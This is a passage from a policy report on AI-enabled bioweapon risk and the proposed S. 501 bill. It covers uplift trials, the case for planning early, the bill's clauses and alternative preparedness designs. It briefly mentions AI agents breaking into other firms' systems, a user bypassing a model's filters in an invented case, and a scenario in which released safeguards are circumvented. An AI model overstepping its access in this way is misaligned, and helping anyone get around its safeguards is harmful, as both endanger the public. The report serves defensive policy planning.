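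The cases are the best public evidence that professional scientists in such countries want American AI for research that could be misused. Outsiders cannot check them, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the people involved. The cases also provide little evidence about the danger most uplift trials measure, which is that AI could help beginners with no laboratory, because these users already had training and, in some cases, apparent access to dangerous viruses.

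Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly not capable enough to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence on today's models is no longer certain. It therefore restricts what its newer Claude Fable 5 will do in biology.

### Has AI crossed a threshold?

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including the ability to help with a biological attack. A month earlier, Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND report about AI-enabled biological weapons, had said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

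Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a threshold. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) says Gates is right about design, but that the next threshold is turning a design into something physical. That still takes DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and he writes that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". On this reading, Gates and Guerra could both be right.

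A more substantial dispute is over how hard the laboratory work is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that critics treat very different skills as one large obstacle. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

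The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the beginners learned to grow cells, and five people finished the core tasks without AI. But 144 of the 153 did not finish, even with eight weeks, a free laboratory and every ingredient on hand. An attacker would also have to get materials without attracting attention and work with something dangerous.

CSIS argues that the barriers to making biological weapons have been falling for decades, and cites three cases as evidence. During the Second World War, the American biological weapons program employed about 4,500 people. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps toward a biological weapon with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, though its attempts failed. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000.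 These cases also suggest that expertise still matters, since the scientists who succeeded were specialists and the cult failed even though it was not short of money.

Some biologists doubt that AI adds much. Kaelber names two, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, both experienced in virus design and AI, and thinks their dismissiveness encourages complacency. He also rejects the idea that AI will soon invent a virus that destroys civilization. In his view, AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but they cannot create a new kind of virus or replace the supplies needed to make one. If so, the best defense is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

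Intent is the hardest part of the risk to measure. An attack requires someone who wants to cause mass harm and has the skill and materials to do it, and AI mainly affects the skill. If AI made everyone with that intent four times as likely to succeed, the danger would still depend on how many such people there are, which nobody knows. Very few people with the skill to make a biological weapon have ever tried. But if AI gives many more people that skill, even a very small share of them could be enough to carry out an attack.

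### What would change each side's mind

Repeating the Active Site trial with late-2026 models and about 600 people, including some with a biology degree, could change minds on both sides. If many more people finished with AI than without it, it would be hard to keep arguing that the need for laboratory skill protects against beginners. If the two groups again did equally well, even though the models now gave correct advice, Rodriguez and colleagues' explanation would look much weaker, and lack of skill would look like a lasting barrier.

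Such a trial would have to be quick to be useful. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when newer models were already available. A single trial that found no effect would therefore reassure people only briefly, but several in a row, each using stronger models than the last, would be much more convincing.

People who emphasize materials would have reason to change their minds if someone without access to a professional laboratory used AI to get a dangerous sequence past a DNA seller's checks. Panjabi is watching for attempted orders like this as one of several warning signs. For those who emphasize intent, the missing evidence is a case in which someone who clearly wanted to cause mass harm got practical help from AI. None of Anthropic's five cases meets that standard. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence of safety, because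 biological attacks were rare before AI and a careful attacker would hide why they were asking.

The dispute over design tools may be the hardest to settle because the most direct proof that AI can design a virus dangerous to people would be to make one, which no responsible scientist would do. Research on leaded gasoline faced a similar ethical limit. Researchers will have to keep working with harmless substitutes, such as viruses that infect bacteria, and people will continue to disagree about how far those results apply to viruses that infect humans.

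## Whether to plan before the harm appears

Researchers may need years to establish how much AI adds to the danger of a biological or chemical attack. In the meantime, Congress has to decide whether HHS should plan for the added danger. Four arguments support planning now, and they concern control, time, permanent losses and politics. Most objections apply only to plans that are expensive or hard to change, but two apply even to a cheap and flexible plan.

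### Control is easiest when people know least

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave the best-known argument for acting early, which he called the dilemma of control:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects.
2. By the time harmful effects appear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
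3. People therefore have to control a technology either before they know what is wrong with it or after control has become difficult.

His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that cars would later cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that once a technology is widespread, the people and companies that benefit from it also resist controls. The FDA faced this resistance over e-cigarettes by 2016.

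The first premise is too strong. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma, and the history of leaded gasoline is one reason to agree. Yandell Henderson foresaw the harm in 1925, but the government did not follow up on his warning.

Where the premise is true, it also counts against detailed planning, since officials cannot write detailed plans for effects they cannot foresee. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong, and he did not think better prediction was the remedy. His dilemma is therefore a better argument for keeping options open than for a detailed AI plan.

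### Defenses take time to build

A defense that takes longer to build than the warning lasts will arrive late unless work starts before the warning. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the national security think tank CNAS, makes this argument and calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective protections take time to develop.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defense takes 24 months to build and officials get a clear warning 6 months before anyone could carry out the attack. If they start building on the day of the warning, the country is unprotected for 24 − 6 = 18 months. The table shows how that gap changes with what officials do and when.

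| What officials do | Months unprotected |
|---|---|
| Spend 6 months writing a strategy after the warning, then build | 24 |
| Start building at the warning | 18 |
| Finish 10 months of the work before the warning | 8 |
| Start building 18 months before the warning | 0 |

The first row is realistic because S. 501 would give HHS about six months to write its strategy. If Congress waited for a clear warning before asking for the strategy, HHS would spend the whole warning period writing it.

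The third row shows that officials can gain a lot without building everything in advance. Some of the slow work, such as agreeing on designs, contracts and legal permissions, is fairly cheap, and doing it early saves as many months as doing the same amount of construction early.

The main weakness of this argument is that officials have to know which defense to build. A vaccine against the wrong virus does not close the gap, and paying for it may leave the government with less money for the right vaccine. This is a good reason to start with work that many defenses share, as South Korea did when it reformed its rules on emergency tests before COVID-19.

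### Losses that cannot be undone

It can make sense to spend more to avoid an irreversible mistake than a reversible one. If waiting risks a permanent loss, and planning takes only money and staff time, officials should plan while they learn more.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two meanings of irreversible loss. The first concerns the value of keeping choices open. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it later, but if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Delaying publication for more tests therefore preserves a choice. The second concerns the loss of something unique and irreplaceable, such as the lives of people who die in a pandemic.

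However, Sunstein points out that time runs in only one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If restrictions on AI delay a medicine by a year, the patients it would have saved that year are as permanently lost as the victims of an attack. Irreversibility therefore settles the matter only if one side's permanent losses are clearly larger or more likely.

As with the swine flu vaccine, comparing early action with waiting is easy for preparations that officials can abandon, such as a strategy, and harder for the actions that follow.

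### What voters reward

The political argument starts from the idea that voters notice relief after a disaster more than damage that preparation prevented. If so, politicians who want votes will spend too much on relief and too little on preparation. Congress should therefore commit the government to preparing before harm appears, for example by requiring a strategy.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the first part of this argument with county data from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending in the previous three years on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defenses. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national changes between elections.

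Healy and Malhotra found that raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. That may partly explain the preparedness result, since nearly all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits.

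Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The benefits continue in later cycles but shrink as defenses wear out. After allowing for this decline and for interest, they valued each dollar of preparedness at about $15. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

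The $15 estimate is imprecise. The margin of error on the damage estimate puts savings in the first cycle alone anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. Healy and Malhotra also note that their figure is an average for past projects. If the government chose the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less than that average. Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to measure what prevents damage, but AI-enabled attacks do not. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much an AI strategy would save.

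Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters care about prevention as well as relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention before relief, and 20 percent would put relief first. They also asked about hypothetical governors running for re-election, and told people that extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from increasing prevention spending as from increasing relief. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on the ballot, a slightly higher rate than for legislature-referred measures in general.

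The two studies can be reconciled. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, but most voters never hear about prevention spending, so they could favor prevention and still fail to reward it. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found a similar pattern in local elections. Prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to town budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors responsible for the plans.

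If lack of information is the problem, publicity might help. In the late 1990s the federal government ran Project Impact, a visible program that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that, relative to the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. They caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

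Public attention also fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees and other flood defenses among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions were different, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. Attention sometimes lasts, however. Former US attorney David Hickton says in The Hill's *Move our pandemic, cybersecurity strategies from ‘panic and neglect’* that governments kept investing in election security for years after 2016.

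A weaker form of the political argument still holds. Voters may well want the government to prepare, but politicians gain little from preparing if nobody notices. A strategy that HHS sends to Congress and then forgets would not change that, but regular public reports on progress might.

### When a plan is worth its cost

A plan that costs C a year is worth having if

p × L × s > C

where p is the chance of the event in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, and s is the share of that loss the plan would avert.

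Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would cause $100 billion in losses and that a plan costing $20 million a year would avert 5 percent of them. The plan would save $5 billion if the attack happened. It breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250, which is $20 million divided by $5 billion.

Now suppose experts can say only that the chance is somewhere between 0.04 percent and 4 percent, a hundredfold range.

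| Yearly chance of attack | Average saving per year | Result after paying $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | $2 million | Loses $18 million |
| 0.4% (1 in 250) | $20 million | Breaks even |
| 4% (1 in 25) | $200 million | Gains $180 million |

The same plan can be well worth its cost or a waste of money, depending on which estimate of the chance of an attack is used. Two people who disagree only about that chance could reach opposite conclusions about the plan, and neither could prove the other wrong.

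A person can support the plan without believing the high estimate. Suppose someone gives the high estimate a 10 percent chance of being right and the low one a 90 percent chance. The average, weighted by those chances, is about 0.44 percent, so the plan just pays for itself. Supporting it on these grounds is reasonable, since people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. But the same reasoning lets anyone who can get a frightening number taken seriously justify almost any amount of spending.

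A cheaper plan avoids much of this difficulty. If officials could avert the same 5 percent for $2 million a year, the plan would at least break even across the whole range. But a strategy averts nothing until somebody carries it out, so officials should not weigh the benefits of the whole program against only the low cost of writing the document.

### Objections to expensive or rigid plans

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on anticipation, meaning attempts to prevent specific harms. *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, argues that anticipation works only if officials know what the harm will be, how likely it is and whether there is an effective remedy. They often cannot know all this. The article therefore favors resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. Resilience depends on resources that are useful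 in many situations, such as wealth, knowledge and capable organizations.

They point out that the US death rate roughly halved during the twentieth century as the country grew richer. But some of that progress came from anticipating harm. Typhoid killed about 27 of every 100,000 Americans a year in the first years of the century and almost none by 1980, in large part because cities filtered and chlorinated their water.

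Resilience works best when the first harm is small enough to learn from. A severe pandemic could kill a great many people before anyone had learned much, and Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. A government also has to build laboratories and train staff before it can use them to recover. His argument is therefore strong against a plan that relies entirely on one forecast, such as a large stockpile of one drug, but much weaker against a plan that strengthens general capacity or that officials can easily revise.

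Sunstein mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible dangers without waiting for proof. The principle has weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and others issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. A. J. Berres had taken much the same position on leaded gasoline in 1925.

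Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle contradicts itself. It forbids steps that create a risk of harm, but regulating a technology and leaving it alone can both create such a risk, so the principle forbids everything and "leads in no direction at all". Blocking AI from answering questions about viruses, for instance, might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a vaccine. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people focus on some risks and overlook others, often without considering how likely the harms are.

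The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, replies in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. It argues, for example, that saving energy instead of drilling for oil offshore avoids a possible catastrophe and creates no appreciable risk. That is a fair point, but people can discover that the risks are unequal only by comparing them, as Sunstein wants them to do.

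Sunstein accepts that some precautions can make sense, such as spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster. His objection largely does not apply to Markey and Budd's bill, because writing a strategy creates few new risks. It would apply if HHS went on to recommend restrictions.

The most practical reason for caution about restrictions is that they could hinder useful research. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mittelsteadt (2024) argues that badly designed rules discourage investment and experiments. One example is a proposal to make developers certify that a model is risk-free before they release it. He considers such certification impossible because laboratory tests have limits, and adds that people discover a technology's dangers through widespread use.

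He is probably right about many of AI's everyday problems. But people learned the dangers of leaded gasoline through widespread use, after it had done great harm, and it would be even worse to discover that way that a model could help someone start a pandemic. CNAS also argues that a disaster could hold back AI more than sensible precautions would, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades.

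The harm to research comes from restrictions, not planning. Mittelsteadt himself wants agencies to have more money, staff and freedom to respond quickly. He writes that the government can resolve problems quickly only if it has already identified them and "put mitigation plans in place".

### Objections to any plan

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organizations write plans partly to reassure people, and that they can do so without showing that the plans would work. If nobody compares a plan's promises with experience, officials and the public may believe they are protected when they are not. Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". His objection applies even to plans that cost little.

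Lee Clarke began studying disaster plans in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls that the town of Valdez, where the Alaskan pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have plans, and claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In one calculation, covering 4,000 barrels, it expected crews to recover 1,500 of the 1,600 barrels that reached the shore. Clarke says that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20 percent of the oil.

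The planners assumed that cleanup would work on large spills because it can work on small ones in sheltered water. Officials approved the plans without requiring realistic tests. In 2020, officials made a similar mistake when they relied on the CDC's earlier success with influenza tests.

In the cost calculation, a fantasy document is a plan for which s, the share of the loss it averts, is close to zero. It can do harm if officials neglect other precautions because they think they already have a plan. The most serious objection to S. 501 is that it may produce such a document, since the bill does not fund the strategy it requires.

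Clarke still wants governments to plan, but in a way that takes account of what has failed before. He blames the disasters he studied partly on people who refused to consider the worst case. An HHS strategy could partly answer his objection by stating which of its measures have worked in a real emergency and which nobody has tried.

The other objection to any AI plan is that an all-hazards approach makes it unnecessary. Doctors would treat people infected with an AI-designed virus in the same hospitals as everyone else, and the country would need tests and vaccines whether the virus came from a laboratory or an animal. General capacity is also useful in emergencies that are much more likely than an AI-enabled attack. Mittelsteadt similarly advises the government not to overemphasize any one risk "without ample evidence".

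This objection changes the cost calculation, which should count only the losses an AI plan would avert beyond those averted by general preparations. In the invented example, the plan averted 5 percent of a $100 billion loss, or $5 billion. If general preparations would have averted $4 billion of that anyway, the AI plan would save only $1 billion. The yearly chance of an attack would then have to be 2 percent, instead of 0.4 percent, for the plan to break even.

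The objection is strong for everything that happens after people fall ill, but weaker for decisions officials would have to make earlier. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the policy researcher Akash Wasil imagines that government testers discover that a new AI model could help someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, and asks what the government should do next. Somebody would have to decide whether to ask the company to withhold the model, whether to warn DNA sellers and hospitals, and who had the authority to do either, and a hospital surge plan would not help with those decisions.

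Wasil was writing about Biden's AI order, which Trump has since revoked, but the gap he described remained. In November 2025 CNAS was still recommending that the government prepare contingency plans for AI emergencies. It also recommended that OSTP plan for making companies share information about dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary sharing proved inadequate. Wasil concedes that AI emergencies could take more forms than pandemics and that scientists understand them less well, which is a reason to keep such plans short and easy to revise.

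HHS would need mostly the same things in an AI-enabled outbreak as in any other. An AI strategy that paid for separate laboratories or stockpiles would be hard to justify, unless they met a need that general preparations could not. A strategy limited to the decisions that arise only with AI would cost far less, and HHS could not rely on its general emergency plans for those decisions.

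## What a strategy for AI health threats would contain

Markey and Budd's bill, S. 501, sets a deadline and a list of contents for the strategy but leaves nearly everything else to HHS. The department could write either a narrow strategy about the decisions that arise only with AI or a broad one that repeats its general emergency plans. The bill's main weakness is that the strategy would describe only HHS's duties, although AI companies, the Commerce Department or the FBI would probably learn of a threat first.

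### The bill, clause by clause

The bill sets no penalty for missing its 180-day deadline, and outsiders would probably struggle to sue over a late report to Congress. The committees would therefore have to press for the report themselves.

While writing the strategy, the HHS Secretary would have to consult companies that develop medical countermeasures and people who understand AI. Consulting DNA sellers, hospitals, state health departments and the Commerce Department would be optional. Both of the required groups may have a commercial interest in the result, because countermeasure makers gain if HHS recommends buying more of their products and AI companies gain if it recommends few restrictions.

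The U.S. Senate text lists five things the strategy must include:

1. A framework for preparedness and response that would reduce the risks of AI misuse.
2. The duties and goals "for which the Secretary is responsible", with metrics for judging whether HHS has met the goals.
3. The gaps in public health capabilities that stand in the way of those goals.
4. Ways to close the gaps.
5. Ways to reduce certain specific risks.

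The second item limits the strategy to HHS. The department could describe what it needs from Commerce or the FBI but could not assign them work. The metrics could be useful if HHS chose ones that measure performance, such as the number of days between identifying a new virus and having a working test in every state. However, the bill does not require anyone to report the results.

The fourth item matters because agencies can recognize a gap without closing it. Before COVID-19, the CDC recognized that it had no plan for using private laboratories but did not develop one.

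The fifth item lists two risks of AI misuse: the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The second overlaps with the first but calls for different preparations, because the drugs the government has stockpiled might not work. The Secretary may add other risks.

Whether the strategy covers chemical weapons would depend on that last provision, under which a Secretary could include them or leave them out. Sen. Ted Budd's press release says the bill is particularly about "biological or chemical weapons", and one of the two studies it cites concerns toxic chemicals, but the bill never mentions them. Chemical weapons would need a separate plan because victims of an attack may need an antidote within minutes or hours, long before anyone could develop a new one.

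HHS would give the strategy to congressional committees "in a manner that does not compromise national security". Some secrecy is sensible because a list of gaps in the country's preparedness would help an attacker. But hospitals and state health departments cannot follow a strategy they have not seen, and the bill does not require a public version.

The bill's only lasting change to the law would be to add the responses covered by the AI strategy to ASPR's coordinating duties. Congress did much the same for cybersecurity in 2019. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *HHS response office tasked with clarifying cybersecurity roles*, Congress revised ASPR's coordinating role and ordered a strategy to clarify who was responsible for what, after a controversial reorganization of HHS's cyber-threat center. HHS had about 18 months to write that strategy, three times as long as the bill would allow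 for the AI strategy.

S. 501 provides no money or new powers, and it doesn't require HHS to update the AI strategy. The U.S. Code's *National Health Security Strategy* provision has required HHS to write a general health security strategy every four years since 2018. The bill would require the AI strategy only once, although evidence about AI's abilities can go out of date within months. HHS could cover AI threats in the general strategy due in 2026 without waiting for Congress, but unless S. 501 becomes law, it wouldn't have to include metrics or list the gaps.

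### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent S. 501 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on February 10, 2025. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the committee had not held a markup, the meeting where members amend and vote on a bill, by July 2026. The bill will expire when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, as they did five weeks after the first version expired, but it would have to start over in committee.

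A similar proposal got further as part of a larger bill. In 2023, senators included an assessment of AI threats to health security in a bill to renew the 2006 preparedness act. The bill would have required the National Academies to report to Congress on the threats and later on what the government had done about them, according to AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407 ("AI Threats to Health Security")*. A committee marked up the bill, and it reached the Senate calendar but expired without a floor vote. The preparedness act still needs renewing, and including the AI strategy in the renewal bill may give the strategy its best chance of passing, although Congress has failed to pass a renewal for years.

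### Three wider designs

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works backward from imagined emergencies. In one, a company's tests show that a new model has dangerous biological abilities. The company adds safeguards and lets anyone download the model, although some of its scientists object. Within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

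Wasil and colleagues asked how the government would detect such a threat, pass the warning to senior officials and respond. Employees of AI companies would probably know first, so the researchers recommend regular government interviews with them, a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, and government auditors inside the companies. They also worry that a junior official could receive a good warning and not know whom to tell, so they propose an AI preparedness office with written plans, contact lists and regular drills.

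The discussion of the biological scenario covers detection and prevention but not how to respond to an outbreak, because prevention matters most when a release is irreversible. But an HHS strategy also has to cover what to do if prevention fails.

CNAS wants the government to notice new AI risks, change policy quickly and handle incidents well. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would lead work on AI risks across the government. A working group led by OSTP and the National Security Council would report regularly to Congress, and officials would review each incident afterward. These proposals would do more than S. 501 to keep plans current. But CNAS's recommendations don't assign HHS a role by name, and its incident plans build on the federal cybersecurity agency's playbooks, which suit a computer attack better than an epidemic.

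Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose the broadest strategy, covering everything from prevention to recovery. They call their approach "deterrence by resilience" and argue that potential attackers have less to gain from a biological attack if the target country can limit the harm and recover quickly. This is plausible for a hostile government that wants a military advantage, but less so for a cult that wants to kill people for its own reasons. The same defenses would save lives in either case.

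The proposals include requirements to test high-risk AI systems before release and to report when something goes wrong. A national monitoring system would test wastewater for signs of disease and use genetic sequencing that can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Investigators would get better tools to determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. HHS would have its own biosecurity team, and a trust fund would release emergency money automatically when certain conditions were met.

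| | Who leads | How the first warning arrives | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 501 | HHS, with ASPR coordinating | Left to HHS | None |
| Wasil and colleagues | A new AI preparedness office | Interviews, a hotline and auditors in companies | More for training and expertise |
| CNAS | CAISI, with an interagency working group | Company reports, whistleblowers and CAISI's tests | More for CAISI |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | Several agencies, with a new HHS biosecurity team | Mandatory testing and reporting, plus disease monitoring | A trust fund and many other programs |

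Under all three wider designs, the first warning is expected to come mainly from inside AI companies, where HHS has no regular presence. These designs, especially the Harvard one, also require more from Congress than S. 501 does. S. 501 would be much easier to pass and carry out, but HHS would have to arrange to get warnings from someone else.

### Deciding in advance what counts as an emergency

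Early in 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father in a remote Cambodian village and killed his daughter. Panjabi, then the senior White House official for biosecurity, had to advise whether to tell President Biden immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

He advised waiting. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained person-to-person transmission. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise in cases, so the president did not need to be told. Panjabi says the trigger kept officials from dismissing a real emergency or overreacting to a false alarm.

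This is one official's account of a decision that turned out well, but it shows what the swine flu program lacked in 1976. It also shows why the wording of a trigger matters. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the Fort Dix outbreak, which never left the base, was "sustained" transmission. A trigger defined by the number of cases, or of separate places with cases, would have left less room for disagreement.

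Panjabi now proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

| What he is watching for | What he wants done |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgment | Independent experts test models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA seller or runs it through an automated laboratory | Design tools mark their output so that investigators can trace it |
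| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | More screening by DNA sellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers and laboratories that customers operate remotely |

The events are well chosen because each would show that AI was helping someone get from information to a physical result. The actions are less convincing as emergency responses. In the Cambodian case, meeting the trigger would have led to a call to the president that night, but most of these actions would take months or years. Some also have to be in place before a trigger can be detected. For example, nobody could tell that an order contained an AI-generated sequence unless design tools were already marking their output. Panjabi's list is therefore better read as protections to build now, with the triggers showing when the need has become urgent.

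A usable trigger would also need rules for who checks it, who acts, how quickly, and when to stop. For example, officials could agree to act if an independent trial found that beginners were twice as likely to complete certain laboratory tasks with a new model as without it. CAISI would tell HHS within a day, and HHS would have two weeks to check whether its diagnostic tests and drugs would work against the most likely threats. Both would stand down if a second trial did not confirm the result. Because such trials take months, officials would also need a faster signal, even a less reliable one, such as the results of tests by the model's developer.

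### What the government already has

Several federal measures already cover parts of a strategy, but the ones that deal with AI models depend on companies' cooperation.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused mainly on speeding up AI development, building data centers and competing abroad. On biology, it called for federally funded institutions to buy DNA only from sellers that screen orders. That proposal became the policy of November 2026. CNAS called the plan "a high-level blueprint" and found that many of its initiatives still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money.

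CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with several leading developers. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added a second channel, described in the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. National security agencies will use classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to examine. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release.

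Thirty days could be enough to warn hospitals or DNA sellers about a dangerous model, but the order is about cybersecurity. It aims to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems, including those of hospitals, before attackers can use new models to exploit them. It doesn't require licensing or safety tests, and it gives the government no power to block a release. If the tests revealed a biological danger, the company would still decide when to release the model.

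On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

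The accord followed incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into other firms' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised to prevent such break-ins and to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called the accord only "a start".

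The accord covers biosecurity, but Panjabi objects that it largely lets companies choose their own safeguards and decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Outside audits could still help if auditors test for biological dangers and publish what they find. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so Congress or the administration could later make parts of it compulsory.

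None of these measures gives HHS a reliable way to learn that a model has become dangerous or that someone is misusing one.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI company notices that a user with no apparent scientific training has bypassed its filters and spent two weeks using its model to plan laboratory work that could produce a dangerous virus. The company bans the account and fixes the filters within a day.

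Two days later, an employee calls a contact at CAISI. Staff there repeat the test and confirm the weakness, but they do not know whether one banned user is worth reporting to anyone else. The following week, the same person orders DNA under a different name. The seller finds the order suspicious, refuses it, and informs an FBI field office. Nobody has compared the two reports, so the FBI treats the order as a minor lead. The buyer has no federal funding and finds a seller that does not screen.

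On day 45, patients with an unfamiliar illness begin arriving at hospitals in one city. The hospitals tell the local health department, which tells the state and the CDC. By law, the HHS Secretary leads the federal medical response and ASPR is the Secretary's main adviser, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security* explains. Neither the Secretary nor ASPR has heard about the banned user or the refused order.

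| Decision | Who makes it | Under what power | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the user | AI company | Its own policy | No general federal duty to report |
| Restrict the model | AI company | Control of its own servers | Impossible for copies people have downloaded |
| Investigate the person | FBI | Criminal law, with a judge's warrant for a search | Nobody connects the two reports |
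| Refuse the DNA order | Each seller | Its own policy or certification rules | A private buyer can try another seller |
| Prepare tests and drugs | HHS Secretary | Emergency use and PREP Act declarations | HHS does not know there is a threat |
| Expand the medical response | HHS Secretary | Public health emergency declaration | The emergency fund may be nearly empty |

The fifth row is the most frustrating because neither declaration requires anyone to be sick first. It is debatable whether the evidence in this case would have justified either one, but HHS could have taken smaller steps weeks earlier. It could have checked whether existing tests would detect the virus, asked manufacturers which drugs might work, and told a few public health laboratories what to look for.

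AI companies should not report every strange question to the government. Most people who ask about viruses are students, scientists or merely curious, and they have a reasonable interest in privacy. Too many reports would also make the serious ones harder to find. These are reasons for companies and the government to agree on what should trigger a report, such as signs that a user is doing the laboratory work as well as asking about it.

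If Congress had passed S. 501, ASPR would have had a clear duty to coordinate the response once HHS knew about the threat. Whether HHS learned of the threat sooner would depend on what it had put in the strategy. The department could agree with CAISI and the FBI on one contact in each agency, which reports they must share within a day, and the first steps to take next. This would need little money and probably no new law. Congress would need to pass a law to require AI companies to report misuse or all DNA sellers to screen orders.

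## Judging a strategy on paper

If Congress passed S. 501, the committees that received HHS's strategy would have to judge it without waiting for an attack. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, does this by checking a strategy against a list of what a sound one should contain. Its auditors are good at spotting what is missing, such as a budget or a named official in charge, but they can't tell from a document whether the plan would work.

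### Six things a strategy should contain

After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published seven national strategies that dealt at least partly with terrorism. A House subcommittee asked GAO to evaluate them, and the auditors found that there was no accepted standard for a national strategy. They proposed one in GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2004). It has six parts, and the seven strategies supplied good and poor examples of each:

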